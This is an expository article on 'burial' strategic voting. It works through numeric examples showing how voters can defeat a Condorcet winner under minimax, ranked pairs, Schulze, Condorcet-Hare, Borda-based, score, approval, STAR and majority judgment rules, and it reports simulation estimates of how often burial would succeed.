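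Green-Armytage points out that some versions of Coombs immediately elect any candidate with a majority of first preferences, which can stop a burial. Suppose 45 voters rank ABC, 30 rank BAC and 25 rank BCA. If the 45 vote ACB instead, burying B, then B has the most last places and is eliminated, although 55 voters rank him first. A then beats C by 75 to 25. With the majority provision, B wins before the last places are counted.

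Anti-plurality, also called veto, elects the candidate with the fewest last places in a single count. It too is immune to compromising and vulnerable to burial, but buriers can easily overshoot. If all 45 of A's supporters in the 100-voter election bury B, C wins with 20 last places. Fewer buriers wouldn't elect A either, because A has 35 last places whatever they do. B and C share the other 65, so at least one of them always has fewer than A.

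## Once there is a cycle, which rules elect the buriers' candidate?

When all 45 of A's supporters bury B in the 100-voter election, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B. Each candidate loses one pairwise contest, so a Condorcet rule needs another way to pick a winner.

Minimax elects the candidate with the fewest voters against them in their worst contest. That number is 55 for A, 60 for B and 65 for C, so A wins and the burial works. On sincere ballots, 15 voters rank C above B, and each burier adds one. The number against A stays at 55 however many of A's supporters bury B. For A to win, more than 55 voters must therefore rank C above B, which takes at least 41 buriers.

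| Voters who bury B | Voters ranking C above B | Minimax result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 34 | 15 to 49 | B wins as Condorcet winner |
| 35 | 50 | B wins, though he ties with C |
| 36 to 39 | 51 to 54 | B wins despite the cycle |
| 40 | 55 | A and B tie |
| 41 to 45 | 56 to 60 | A wins |

So 36 buriers can make the cycle, but A needs more than nine in ten of his supporters to profit from it.

Ranked pairs and Schulze have the same threshold. Ranked pairs sorts the pairwise victories by size and locks them in from the largest down, skipping any that would complete a cycle. The candidate with no locked defeat wins. If all 45 bury B, the rule locks A's victory over C (65 votes) and C's over B (60), then skips B's over A (55), so A wins. With 38 buriers, C's victory over B has 53 votes, so the rule skips that one instead and B wins.

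Schulze compares chains of pairwise wins, and a chain's strength is the smallest winning vote total in it. When all 45 of A's supporters bury B, A's strongest chain to B runs through C and has strength 60, while B's strongest chain to A is direct and has strength 55. A also has the stronger chain against C, 65 to 55, so A wins. With only 38 buriers, A's chain to B drops to 53 and B wins.

In any cycle of three candidates, ranked pairs and Schulze both in effect ignore the smallest victory and elect the candidate who lost that contest. Minimax elects the same candidate. Green-Armytage and colleagues list Kemeny and Young as two more rules that agree with minimax when there are three candidates. With four or more, these rules can elect different candidates.

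### Four rules that finish with Hare

The Condorcet-Hare rules resolve a cycle by looking at first preferences instead of the size of defeats. Green-Armytage describes four of them:

- Woodall's rule runs an ordinary Hare count and elects whichever member of the Smith set lasts longest in it.
- Benham's rule drops the candidate with the fewest first preferences, one at a time, until somebody beats everyone else who is left.
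- Smith-Hare, which he calls Smith-AV, removes everyone outside the Smith set and runs Hare on the rest.
- Tideman's rule also starts by removing everyone outside the Smith set. It then drops the candidate with the fewest first preferences, works out the Smith set again, and repeats.

Suppose again that all 45 of A's supporters bury B. The first preferences are 45 for A, 40 for B and 15 for C, and all three candidates are in the Smith set. Under Benham's rule, C is eliminated and B then beats A by 55 to 45. Smith-Hare and Tideman's rule remove nobody at the start, so they also eliminate C and elect B. In Woodall's Hare count, C is eliminated first and A second, so B lasts longest and wins. The burial creates a cycle but does not change the winner under any of these rules.

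The four rules are equivalent with three candidates but can elect different winners with more. In one of Green-Armytage's examples, six voters rank DABC, five rank BCAD and four rank CABD. A, B and C form a cycle and D loses to all of them, but D has the most first preferences. Smith-Hare and Tideman's rule remove D first, so D's six ballots go to A, and A wins. Woodall's and Benham's rules keep D in, so A has no first preferences and is eliminated first, and B wins.

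Burial fails here because pushing B from second place to third takes no first preferences from B. A's supporters can make C beat B, but that doesn't make C any harder to eliminate. According to the page *Condorcet-IRV hybrid methods* on the voting wiki Electowiki, dark horses usually have little first-choice support, so the Hare count eliminates them.

### When the target has too few first preferences

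That defence depends on C going out before B. Here is an election with the same 45 ABC voters but with much less first-choice support for B:

- 45 voters rank ABC
- 10 voters rank BAC
- 10 voters rank BCA
- 35 voters rank CBA

B is still the sincere Condorcet winner, by 55 to 45 over A and 65 to 35 over C, so a Condorcet-Hare rule elects him. If A's supporters bury B, C beats him by 80 to 20, which creates a cycle. This time the Hare count eliminates B, who has only 20 first preferences, and A wins by beating C 55 to 45.

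Only 16 of A's supporters, about a third, need to bury B, because C can complete the cycle by beating B by any margin. Truncation also works if 31 of A's supporters list only A. In a more extreme example from Electowiki, 49 voters rank A and then B, three list only B, and 48 rank C and then B. B is the Condorcet winner despite having only three first preferences. If the 49 leave B off their ballots, A wins, though five of them would be enough.

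Minimax holds up better than the Condorcet-Hare rules in some elections, including the one with 35 CBA voters. After the burial, A (the buriers' first choice) and C (their last) have each lost by 55 to 45, so they tie under minimax. If one of the ABC voters had sincerely ranked BAC instead, burying B would have elected C outright under minimax, while Condorcet-Hare would still have elected A.

B doesn't have to start in last place to be vulnerable. Suppose 48 voters rank ABC, 15 rank BAC, 15 rank BCA and 22 rank CBA. If the 48 all vote ACB, C has the fewest first preferences and drops out, and B beats A by 52 to 48. But if nine of the 48 vote CAB instead, C has 31 first preferences to B's 30, so B drops out and A beats C by 54 to 46.

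With eight such voters, B and C tie for last place, and with 14, C wins the election. A's supporters would have to agree to bury B and decide which nine to 12 of them should put their least favourite candidate first.

### Why a third of first preferences is enough

Such coordination could not have worked in the first election, where B had 40 first preferences. A and C had 60 between them, so they couldn't both have as many as B. In a three-candidate race under Hare, voters who all prefer someone else cannot displace a Condorcet winner who has more than a third of the first preferences.

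Suppose some voters who prefer A to B try to elect A instead of B. For A to win, B has to be eliminated. That can't happen in the last round, where he would face A, because the majority who prefer B to A haven't changed their ballots. To be eliminated in the first round, B would need to have the fewest first preferences. But everyone who ranks B first prefers him to A, so none of them is among the voters trying to elect A. B therefore keeps all his first preferences, and a candidate with more than a third of the first preferences can't come last of three.

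Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, extends this to any number of candidates. He defines a **Super Condorcet Winner** as a candidate who has more than an average share of first preferences in every group that includes him and at least one other candidate, counting only the candidates in that group. That means more than half against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on. By the same argument, whichever candidates are left when the strategists hope to eliminate him, his sincere votes put him above the average, so someone else must be last. Durand notes that the result also covers all four Condorcet-Hare rules.

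De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) point out in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* that a candidate can fall short of this standard and still be safe. For example, if 49 voters rank CBA, 31 rank BAC and 20 rank ABC, B is the Condorcet winner with 31 first preferences, just under a third. The 20 voters who prefer A to B can't prevent A's elimination, because B has at least 31 votes and C at least 49 whatever they do. The 49 who prefer C to B could get B eliminated if some of them ranked A first, but A would then beat C by at least 51 to 49.

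Such exceptions seem to need a lopsided race like this one. De Panafieu and colleagues prove that if every ranking is equally likely and the electorate is very large, Hare is almost always open to manipulation when there is no Super Condorcet Winner. In their construction, some strategists first get the unwanted candidates eliminated. Others then share their votes among the remaining rivals so that each rival passes the target.

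### Does electing the Condorcet winner make Hare easier to manipulate?

Hare is immune to burial. Condorcet-Hare loses that immunity by adding a Condorcet provision, a clause that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, but the provision doesn't make Hare more vulnerable to strategy overall. Green-Armytage et al. and Durand et al. independently proved that, for most rules, if no group can gain by changing its ballots in a given election, then no group can gain there after the provision is added.

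The theorem's one assumption about the original rule is that a majority that knows how everyone else will vote can always elect any candidate it wants. Plurality, two-round runoff, Hare, Borda, Coombs, approval and score voting all satisfy this. Anti-plurality doesn't, because a majority can't always stop some other candidate from getting fewer last-place votes than the majority's candidate.

The proof is short. Take an election in which no group can gain under Hare, and call the winner W.

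1. No majority prefers another candidate to W. If one did, it could have elected that candidate, and we assumed that no group could gain.
2. Nobody except W can therefore be the Condorcet winner, so the provision leaves W as the sincere winner.
3. Suppose a group now wants to elect Y. Its members already rank Y above W, so they can't give Y a majority over W, and Y can't become the Condorcet winner.
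4. Y can then win only if there is no Condorcet winner and Hare elects him on the new ballots. But that would be a successful manipulation of Hare, which we have ruled out.

The theorem covers all kinds of manipulation together, so it does not rule out burial. It shows that burial under this version of Condorcet-Hare can work only in elections where some group could already have gained under Hare by other means. In the election with 35 CBA voters, plain Hare drops B first and elects A. Eight of the CBA voters can compromise by voting BCA, which gets C eliminated instead and elects B. With the provision, B wins on sincere ballots and the CBA voters don't need to compromise, but A's supporters can now gain by burying B.

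A count of manipulable elections gives both cases equal weight, but they are quite different for the voters. The strategists elect B, the sincere Condorcet winner, under Hare but defeat B under Condorcet-Hare. Someone who cares mostly about electing Condorcet winners might still prefer Condorcet-Hare, because it elects B when everyone votes sincerely.

Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that with three candidates, Hare and Condorcet-Hare are open to manipulation in exactly the same elections. With more candidates, Condorcet-Hare can resist manipulation where Hare does not. In the nine-voter example of a resistant Condorcet winner, Hare eliminates A in the first round. Whoever it then elects, seven of the nine voters prefer A to the winner and could have elected A by ranking A first. Condorcet-Hare elects A, and voters who prefer another candidate cannot get that candidate elected by voting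 insincerely.

This result has two limits. The theorem is about the simplest hybrid, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise runs Hare on all the candidates. The four rules above all match it when there are three candidates, but not always when there are more. Durand and colleagues also show that when voters may rank candidates equal, the theorem holds only if a Condorcet winner needs more than half of *all* voters in each contest. If he only has to beat each rival among those who express a preference, adding the Condorcet provision to Hare can make an election manipulable that was safe under Hare alone, as in their example with 100 voters and four candidates.

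### Rules that use Borda scores

Several Condorcet rules turn to the Borda count in a cycle. Black's rule elects the candidate with the highest Borda score. Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest score, and Nanson's removes everyone at or below the average in each round. (Baldwin and Nanson don't need a separate Condorcet provision, because a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score.)

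Warren Smith (2008), in *"Burial" strategy in Condorcet methods*, reports an election that Chris Benham, who proposed Benham's rule, devised to compare them:

- 46 voters cast ABC
- 44 voters cast BCA, but sincerely prefer BAC
- 5 voters cast CAB
- 5 voters cast CBA

On sincere ballots, A beats B by 51 to 49 and C by 90 to 10. On the ballots cast, C beats A by 54 to 46 and B beats C by 90 to 10, creating a cycle. Minimax elects B because 51 voters oppose B in B's worst contest, compared with 54 for A. Ranked pairs and Schulze also elect B. Again the buriers need to be nearly unanimous, since at least 42 of the 44 must bury A for B to win.

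The Borda scores are 139 for B, 97 for A and 64 for C. Black's rule elects B. Nanson's rule does too, because it removes both A and C, whose scores are below the average of 100. Baldwin's rule removes only C, and A then beats B by 51 to 49. (Smith calls this rule "Nanson-Baldwin", although Nanson's and Baldwin's rules elect different candidates here.) Condorcet-Hare also removes C, who has the fewest first preferences (10), and elects A.

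Baldwin's success here depends on C being weak. In a second example of Benham's, 49 voters sincerely prefer CAB but cast CBA, 31 rank ACB, 17 rank BAC and three rank ABC. A is again the sincere Condorcet winner. After the burial, A's Borda score is 85, against 86 for B and 129 for C. Baldwin's rule eliminates A by one point and then elects C, as the buriers wanted. Condorcet-Hare eliminates B, who has 17 first preferences to A's 34, and then elects A, who beats C by 51 to 49.

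The next table sets these two elections beside the two in which A's supporters bury B, assuming that all of them do so.

| | 45/20/20/15 | 45/10/10/35 | Benham's first | Benham's second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target's first preferences** | 40 | 20 | 46 | 34 |
| **Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze** | Beneficiary | Beneficiary and dark horse tie | Beneficiary | Beneficiary |
| **Black** | Beneficiary | Dark horse | Beneficiary | Beneficiary |
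| **Nanson** | Beneficiary | Dark horse | Beneficiary | Beneficiary |
| **Baldwin** | Depends on a tie-break | Beneficiary | Target | Beneficiary |
| **Condorcet-Hare** | Target | Beneficiary | Target | Target |

Condorcet-Hare protects the target in the three elections where he has more than a third of the first preferences, as it must. None of the other rules protects him reliably. In Baldwin's first entry, B and C tie for the lowest Borda score at 95 points each, and B survives only if the tie-break eliminates C. If just one of the 45 ACB voters voted CAB instead, B would be alone in last place and A would win.

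The second column shows how burial can backfire under Black's rule. Each burier moves a point from B to C, while A's score stays the same. With all 45 burying B, C has 125 points and A has 100, so the buriers' least favourite candidate wins. Warren Smith argues that this danger grows when there are several dark horses of about equal strength, since burial raises all their scores and one of them is likely to pass the beneficiary. Baldwin's rule has the opposite weakness in such a race, because the buried candidate tends to be eliminated first and the count then continues as if he had never stood. Benham objected that real elections often have only two strong candidates, as in his first example, where Black does badly and Baldwin does well.

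Copeland's rule elects the candidate who wins the most pairwise contests. In a cycle of three, each candidate wins exactly one, so all three tie and the tie-break decides the winner. Durand notes that with three candidates, Copeland's rule can coincide with either Black's rule or Condorcet-Hare. On Benham's first set of ballots, breaking the tie by Borda score would elect B, and breaking it by Hare would elect A.

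### The price of the Hare count

Green-Armytage shows that Condorcet-Hare rules, like Hare, are not monotonic. In the push-over election with 12 ABC, six BCA and seven CAB voters, two of A's supporters elect him under Hare by ranking him last. There is a cycle both before and after they change their ballots, so a Condorcet-Hare rule runs the same count as Hare, and the change elects A under that rule too.

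The buriers in the election with 48 ABC voters used the same trick. A lost when all 48 voted ACB, but won when nine of them moved him down to second. So the lack of monotonicity can help a burial succeed when the target has less than a third of the first preferences.

Nonmonotonicity does less damage here than under plain Hare, however. Durand and colleagues note that a Condorcet rule can break monotonicity only between two sets of ballots that both lack a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner who is moved up remains the Condorcet winner, and moving any other candidate up can't make a different candidate the Condorcet winner.

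Hare has no such limit. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, Mary Peltola won under Hare although Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner. According to *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025), gaining votes could have made Peltola lose to Begich. A Condorcet-Hare rule would have elected Begich on the ballots cast, and moving Peltola up could not have helped him. Graham-Squire and McCune, cited in the same paper, found few elections in which such a reversal was possible even under Hare.

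Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Black's rule are all monotonic, but they all let the buriers win in three of the four elections in the table or come close to it. Condorcet-Hare looks like the better choice for anyone who worries more about burial than about an occasional monotonicity failure inside a cycle. Baldwin's and Nanson's rules are harder to defend on these grounds because they also fail monotonicity but protect the target much less.

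## How does burial work when voters give ratings?

A ranked ballot has a fixed set of places, so a voter who moves B down must move someone else up. On a rated ballot, she can lower B and leave the other candidates where they are. Suppose the 100 voters rate the candidates from 0 to 5, giving 5 to their first choice, 3 to their second and 0 to their last:

- 45 voters give A 5, B 3 and C 0
- 20 voters give B 5, A 3 and C 0
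- 20 voters give B 5, C 3 and A 0
- 15 voters give C 5, B 3 and A 0

B has 380 points, A has 285 and C has 135. The pairwise contests are the same as before, so B is still the Condorcet winner.

### Score voting needs no dark horse

Score voting, also called range voting, elects the candidate with the highest total score. On sincere ballots, B wins by 95 points. If A's 45 supporters all cut B's score from 3 to 0, B falls to 245 and A wins with 285. Only 32 of them need to bury B, because each one who does so takes 3 points from B's total.

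Lowering B's rating leaves C's total at 135, whereas under the Borda count each burier had to give C the point that B lost. Warren Smith (2018), in *STAR voting*, points out that with three candidates, a score voter never has to rate two of them in the opposite order to her real preference to get the most from her ballot. Raising C above B would only help C.

That makes burial easy to carry out and hard to detect. A voter who prefers B to C can give A a 5 and both of the others a 0, and the ballot will look the same as an honest one from someone who dislikes B and C equally. Zender (2022), in *Condorcet Breakdown and Strategic Voting in Simple Election Methods*, finds that score voting makes successful burying highly likely.

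### Approval voting and the game of chicken

Approval voting is score voting with only two ratings, 0 and 1. If voters approve everyone they rated 3 or higher, B has 100 approvals, A has 65 and C has 35. A wins if 36 of A's supporters stop approving B.

It is debatable whether voters who withhold approval from their second choice are being insincere, since a voter whose order is ABC can approve A alone, or A and B, without misstating that order. According to Brams and Sanver's *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting* (2005), the possible outcomes of approval voting include those of scoring rules, the single transferable vote and Condorcet rules. The winner can therefore depend on how far down their order voters approve candidates. This matters in practice in St. Louis, Missouri, where a proposal to replace plurality with approval voting won 68% of the vote, as Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023)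 report.

Deciding whom to approve is hardest for voters who share an opponent. The political scientist Jack Nagel described their problem in *The Burr Dilemma in Approval Voting* (2007), which Smith and Smith quote. Suppose 34 voters prefer X to Y, 26 prefer Y to X, and all 60 dislike Z. The other 40 voters approve only Z.

| | Y's supporters approve both | Y's supporters approve only Y |
|---|---|---|
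| **X's supporters approve both** | X and Y tie with 60 | Y wins with 60 |
| **X's supporters approve only X** | X wins with 60 | Z wins with 40 |

Each group does best if it withholds approval and the other doesn't. If more than 20 voters on each side withhold it, Z wins. Nagel compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

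Nagel's historical case is the American presidential election of 1800, when each elector had two equal votes and Thomas Jefferson tied with Aaron Burr. He blames the tie more on this tension between allies than on miscalculation. Smith and Smith reply that the allies did not bring each other down, since both finished ahead of their opponents. They think Portugal's 1986 election is a more plausible example of harm.

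They also argue that a finer scale would help, because a voter could give her favourite 99 and his ally 97. If both groups do this, X gets 5,888 points, Y 5,872 and Z 3,960. Y's supporters can still make Y win by cutting X to 96, so they are still tempted to do it. But the allied groups can now lower each other's candidates a long way in retaliation before Z wins. If each group gives the other's candidate the same score, Z wins only when that score is 22 or lower.

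Approval voting can also help allies who disagree about which candidate is better only because they lack information. Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2013), in *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, show that a majority divided in this way does better in theory under approval voting than under plurality, because some of its members approve both candidates. Nagel's factions have a harder problem, because they would still want different winners if they knew more about the candidates.

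### STAR voting brings the dark horse back

STAR stands for "score then automatic runoff". Voters rate the candidates from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals become finalists. Each voter's ballot then counts as one vote for whichever finalist they rated higher, or for neither if they rated them equally.

On sincere ballots, B and A are the finalists, and B wins by 55 to 45. If A's supporters cut B to 0, B still comes second with 245 points and wins the runoff by the same margin. To elect A, they have to keep B out of the runoff by raising C's total above B's. The table shows the results when all 45 of A's supporters cast the same ballot, with A's total always at 285.

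| Ballot cast by A's supporters | B's total | C's total | Finalists | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5, B 3, C 0 (sincere) | 380 | 135 | A and B | B, 55–45 |
| A 5, B 0, C 0 | 245 | 135 | A and B | B, 55–45 |
| A 5, B 0, C 3 | 245 | 270 | A and C | A, 65–35 |
| A 5, B 0, C 4 | 245 | 315 | A and C | A, 65–35 |
| A 5, B 0, C 5 | 245 | 360 | A and C | C, 35–20 |
| A 5, B 1, C 4 | 290 | 315 | B and C | C, 60–40 |

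Burial works if A's supporters give B 0 and C either 3 or 4. At least 41 of the 45 must take part if they give C 3, but 36 are enough if they give C 4. If they give C 5, their ballots no longer favour A over C in the runoff, and C, their last choice, wins.

Smith notes that STAR gives the same result as Baldwin's rule, the Borda count with eliminations, if there are three candidates and every ballot rates them 2, 1 and 0. In the 100-voter election, burial under Baldwin's rule left B and C tied for last place. STAR's longer scale lets A's supporters break that tie in their favour, because they can give C up to four-fifths of A's rating instead of half.

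Lowering the target can be enough by itself if the third candidate already has a high total. Take these ratings:

- 27 voters give X 5, Y 3 and Z 0
- 28 voters give Y 5, X 3 and Z 0
- 45 voters give Z 5, Y 1 and X 0

Y has 266 points, Z has 225 and X has 219, so Y and Z reach the runoff, which Y wins by 55 to 45. If X's supporters all lower their rating of Y to 1, Y falls to 212 points. X then reaches the runoff and beats Z, also by 55 to 45. The think tank Sightline Institute (2017) describes this incentive, which arises because the points a voter gives her second choice can keep her favourite out of the runoff.

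Sightline adds that the runoff gives her a reason to leave her second choice some points anyway, and in this election the reason is strong. If both allied groups cut each other's candidate to 1, Y reaches the runoff and beats Z. If both cut to 0, Y still reaches the runoff, but the 27 ballots from X's supporters now rate Y and Z equally, and Z wins by 45 to 28. The allied groups still face a game of chicken under STAR, but cautious voters can help prevent a Z victory by giving their second choice 1 instead of 0.

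### Is burial "not a viable tactic" under STAR?

The campaign website STAR Voting concludes that burying is "not a viable tactic". Its main argument is that a voter who doubts her favourite can beat her second choice in the runoff must think her favourite is competing for the second spot in that runoff. The worst thing she could do, it says, is give points to a third candidate, who might take that spot.

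The Equal Vote Coalition's *Strategic STAR Voting?* draws on a paper by Samuel Merrill and Jack Nagel. It says that to bury successfully under STAR voting, a voter must be confident that her favourite will reach the runoff and would beat a weaker candidate there, but unsure that he can beat her second choice. The coalition argues that if she is unsure he can beat her second choice, she can't be confident that he will reach the runoff.

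In the 100-voter election, she can. A trails B but is 150 points ahead of C, so A's supporters have good reason to expect A to reach the runoff. They also have good reason to expect that A would lose to B but beat C.

In this example, only A's supporters use burial, while C's supporters vote sincerely. This also contradicts the campaign's claim that burial requires opposing factions to act together against a consensus candidate.

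Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, give the campaign less support than it suggests. They find that some features of multistage procedures encourage strictly insincere voting in some cases. *Approval with Runoff* (2022) proves a related result for rules that use approvals to choose two finalists and rankings to choose between them. If such a rule never elects a candidate when everyone prefers the same other candidate, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

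The argument about risk is better. In the last row of the table, A's supporters give B 1 point and C 4. A finishes five points behind B and misses the runoff, where all 45 ballots from A's supporters count for C against B. C, their last choice, wins, as the campaign warns can happen.

Emily Dempsey, who defends STAR, gave a more careful account in an online discussion, *Critique of STAR (single-winner)* (2018). She granted that voters have some incentive to bury a candidate they quite like under one their favourite is more likely to beat. But under STAR the same ballot also decides the runoff, so a burier's vote may go to the finalist they like less. A separate second round would remove that danger. A's supporters could give C 5 in the first round, then vote for A in the second, and A would win by 65 to 35.

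Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, tested the incentive in 10,000 simulated electorates, each with six candidates and 101 voters. They changed the ballots of a strategic faction one at a time until the winner changed, then measured how much the voter who tipped the result had gained or lost. Burial was "strongly disincentivized" under STAR, which means that its average payoff was clearly negative. (Wolk is executive director of the Equal Vote Coalition, which promotes STAR.)

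That is decent evidence against burying as a general habit, but weaker evidence against burying by a faction that can recognise a favourable election, because the average includes all the elections in which such a faction would vote sincerely. In the same test, no strategy was worth using on average under Smith/Minimax, which applies minimax within the Smith set, yet burial elects A under that rule in the 100-voter election. Wolk and colleagues also define burial narrowly, as rating a rival frontrunner below weaker candidates whom the voter likes less, so cutting B to 0 without raising C doesn't count.

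### Majority judgment: crossing the median

Balinski and Laraki (2007) set out majority judgment in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*. It elects the candidate with the highest median grade. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) defines the median grade as the highest grade that an absolute majority supports. In the 100-voter election, 65 voters give A at least 3 but only 45 give him more, so his median grade is 3. B's is also 3, and C's is 0.

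To break a tie, the rule removes one median grade from each tied candidate and compares the new medians, repeating this until they differ. After 11 removals, A's median rises to 5 while B's is still 3, so A wins on sincere ballots and his supporters don't need to bury anyone.

Now B's supporters have a reason to bury A. Of the 55 voters who prefer B to A, 35 already give A 0 and can't go lower. The other 20 give him 3, and B wins if 10 of them lower that to 2 or less. Lowering it to 0 gains them nothing more. Under score voting every point counts, but here lowering a grade can change A's median only if the grade moves from at or above the median to below it, so a voter who honestly graded A below the median can't bring it down any further.

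*Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) notes, however, that majority judgment is only partially strategy-proof when the aim is to rank candidates, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out full protection. Resistance to burial also depends heavily on the tie-break. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) describes an alternative called typical judgment, which takes the median, adds the share of voters who gave a higher grade and subtracts the share who gave a lower one. Under this rule, B scores 3.40 (3 + 0.40 − 0) and A scores 3.10 (3 + 0.45 − 0.35), so B wins if everyone votes sincerely. If 31 of A's supporters lower their grades for B to below 3, B drops to 3.09 and A wins.

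### Using ratings to settle a cycle

Some Condorcet rules work out the pairwise results from the ballots and use the ratings themselves only if there is a cycle. One of them, Smith//Score, elects the member of the Smith set with the highest total rating.

In the 100-voter election, this makes burial easier than under minimax. If A's supporters give A 5, C 1 and B 0, C beats B by 60 to 40 and completes the cycle. The totals are 285 for A, 245 for B and 180 for C, so A wins. The strategy needs 36 of A's supporters to bury B, compared with 41 under minimax.

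Electowiki's *Condorcet-cardinal hybrid methods* argues that such rules make up for this by giving the target's supporters an easy defence. Under Smith//Approval, which uses approvals only to settle a cycle, everyone who prefers B to A can approve B but not A. B then has at least 55 approvals and A has only 45. If there is a Condorcet winner, these voters have risked nothing because the approvals don't count.

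Green-Armytage makes a more ambitious proposal in *Cardinal-weighted pairwise comparison*. Rankings still determine who wins each pairwise contest, but ratings determine how strong the victory is. The strength of B's victory over A is B's rating minus A's, added up over the voters who rank B above A. A rule such as ranked pairs then uses these strengths to settle any cycle, dropping the weakest victory if there are three candidates.

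Green-Armytage expects this to make false cycles harder to exploit because a burier can't give full weight to every contest. If she rates A at 5 and B at 0, she has five points to divide between A's victory over C and C's victory over B. Rating C higher moves points from A's victory over C to C's victory over B.

In the 100-voter election, B's victory over A has a strength of 185. The 20 BAC voters contribute two points each, the 20 BCA voters five each, and the 15 CBA voters three each. A's supporters can't reduce this total because their ballots aren't included in it. They can only try to make both other victories stronger.

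| Buriers' rating of C | B over A | A over C | C over B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 240 | 75 | B |
| 2 | 185 | 195 | 120 | B |
| 3 | 185 | 150 | 165 | C |
| 4 | 185 | 105 | 210 | C |

A never wins when all 45 voters rate A at 5 and B at 0, even if they give C different ratings. The strengths of A's victory over C and C's victory over B then always add up to 315, so at least one of them is below 158, and B's victory over A is never the weakest.

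There is a general limit behind this. In a three-way cycle, no voter can contribute more than the full length of the rating scale to the three victories combined. With 100 voters and a scale from 0 to 5, the three strengths add up to at most 500, and the weakest can't exceed 166⅔. A victory stronger than that can't be dropped, whatever the buriers do. (Green-Armytage notes that the limit doesn't apply to cycles of four or more candidates, though he thinks strong victories are still very hard to overturn there.)

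However, the strength of B's victory over A, 185, is not far above the limit, and it depends on how the voters who prefer B to A rate the two candidates. Suppose the BAC voters give A 4 instead of 3, and the CBA voters give B 1 instead of 3. Nobody's ranking changes, but the strength of B's victory over A falls to 135. If A's supporters give C 3 and B 0, A's victory over C has a strength of 170 and C's victory over B has a strength of 195. The rule drops B's victory over A, the weakest of the three, and A wins.

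Green-Armytage would answer that burial then succeeds mostly where it does the least damage. He assumes that if one side cares a lot about whether A or B wins, the other side usually will too, so the voters with the most to gain from burying will find it hardest. In the altered election, though, A's supporters still rate A at 5 and B at 3, so they have as much reason to bury B as before. They can now do it only because other voters have changed their ratings.

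## How often do simulations find that burial would work?

A single worked example can prove only that burial is possible under a voting rule. To estimate how often voters would get the chance to use it, researchers simulate thousands of elections. They know every voter's true preferences because they generate those preferences themselves.

In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage starts each trial by drawing the voters' preferences and finding the sincere winner. For each other candidate, a program changes only the ballots of voters who prefer that candidate to the sincere winner, then counts again. If any of these candidates can win this way, the election is vulnerable under the rule. The rule's rate is the share of elections that are vulnerable.

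The result depends on which ballot changes the simulation allows. In the test of burial alone, the strategists all move the sincere winner to the bottom of their ballots and change nothing else. In the test of compromising alone, they all move the challenger to the top. In a combined test, they do both. In the broadest test, each strategist may cast any ballot. This creates too many combinations to try one by one, so Green-Armytage wrote a separate procedure for each voting rule.

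### Where the preferences come from

In the simplest artificial electorate, called impartial culture, each voter picks a ranking at random, and every ranking is equally likely. With three candidates, about a sixth of the voters hold each of the six rankings.

In a spatial model, voters and candidates have positions on one or more issues, and voters prefer the candidates closest to them. Green-Armytage draws all the positions from a bell curve centred on the same point. A single issue gives a left-to-right spectrum, while with four issues a voter can be close to a candidate on taxes and far from him on three unrelated issues.

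The third source is real opinion from the American National Election Studies, which asked people to rate politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage uses the answers from 1968 to 2008, when respondents rated between 7 and 12 politicians in each presidential election year. He treats every possible set of three politicians as a separate election, which gives 931 elections, and does the same for larger sets. Most of these contests never took place, but the respondents had no obvious reason to hide their opinions.

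### Burial on its own

The table gives the percentage of elections in which burial alone would succeed. The spatial elections have 99 voters and four issues, and the impartial-culture elections have 29 voters.

| Rule | Spatial, 3 candidates | Spatial, 6 | Survey, 3 | Survey, 6 | Impartial culture, 3 | Impartial culture, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plurality, runoff, Hare** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
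| **Minimax** | 14.8 | 30.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| **Borda** | 29.4 | 59.3 | 29.7 | 53.8 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| **Approval** | 37.4 | 81.0 | 49.5 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 90.2 |
| **Score** | 37.4 | 86.9 | 44.8 | 87.3 | 63.5 | 96.4 |
| **Coombs** | 38.2 | 85.9 | 64.7 | 97.9 | 87.1 | 99.9 |

In the spatial model with three candidates, burial would work in about one election in seven under minimax and in more than one in three under approval, score and Coombs. The rate for every vulnerable rule is higher with six candidates, where there are more challengers to help and more dark horses to use. The results are similar in the survey elections, where burial would work most often under Coombs by a clear margin.

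Zender studied the same question with numerical and analytical methods and found successful burying "quite unlikely" under a simple Condorcet rule, highly likely under score voting and impossible under plurality and Hare. Green-Armytage's table has the same order, though some readers may not consider one election in seven quite unlikely.

The figures for approval voting depend on Green-Armytage's assumption that sincere voters approve every candidate they like better than their own average for the field. If they approved only their favourites, buriers would have fewer approvals to withdraw.

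The Borda figures probably understate how often burial could work, because the program makes every eligible voter bury. Suppose 46 voters rank ABC, 10 rank BAC, 10 rank BCA and 34 rank CBA. B wins with a Borda score of 120, against 102 for A and 78 for C. If between 19 and 23 of the ABC voters bury B, A wins. If all 46 do, C wins with 124 points, so the burial-only test would record this election as safe.

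### Combining burial with compromising

The next table compares the tests for three candidates, again with 99 voters and four issues. All figures are percentages.

| Rule | Burial alone | Compromising alone | Both together | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hare** | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| **Minimax** | 14.8 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| **Plurality** | 0 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| **Coombs** | 38.2 | 0 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
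| **Borda** | 29.4 | 11.8 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| **Score** | 37.4 | 11.8 | 46.9 | 46.9 |
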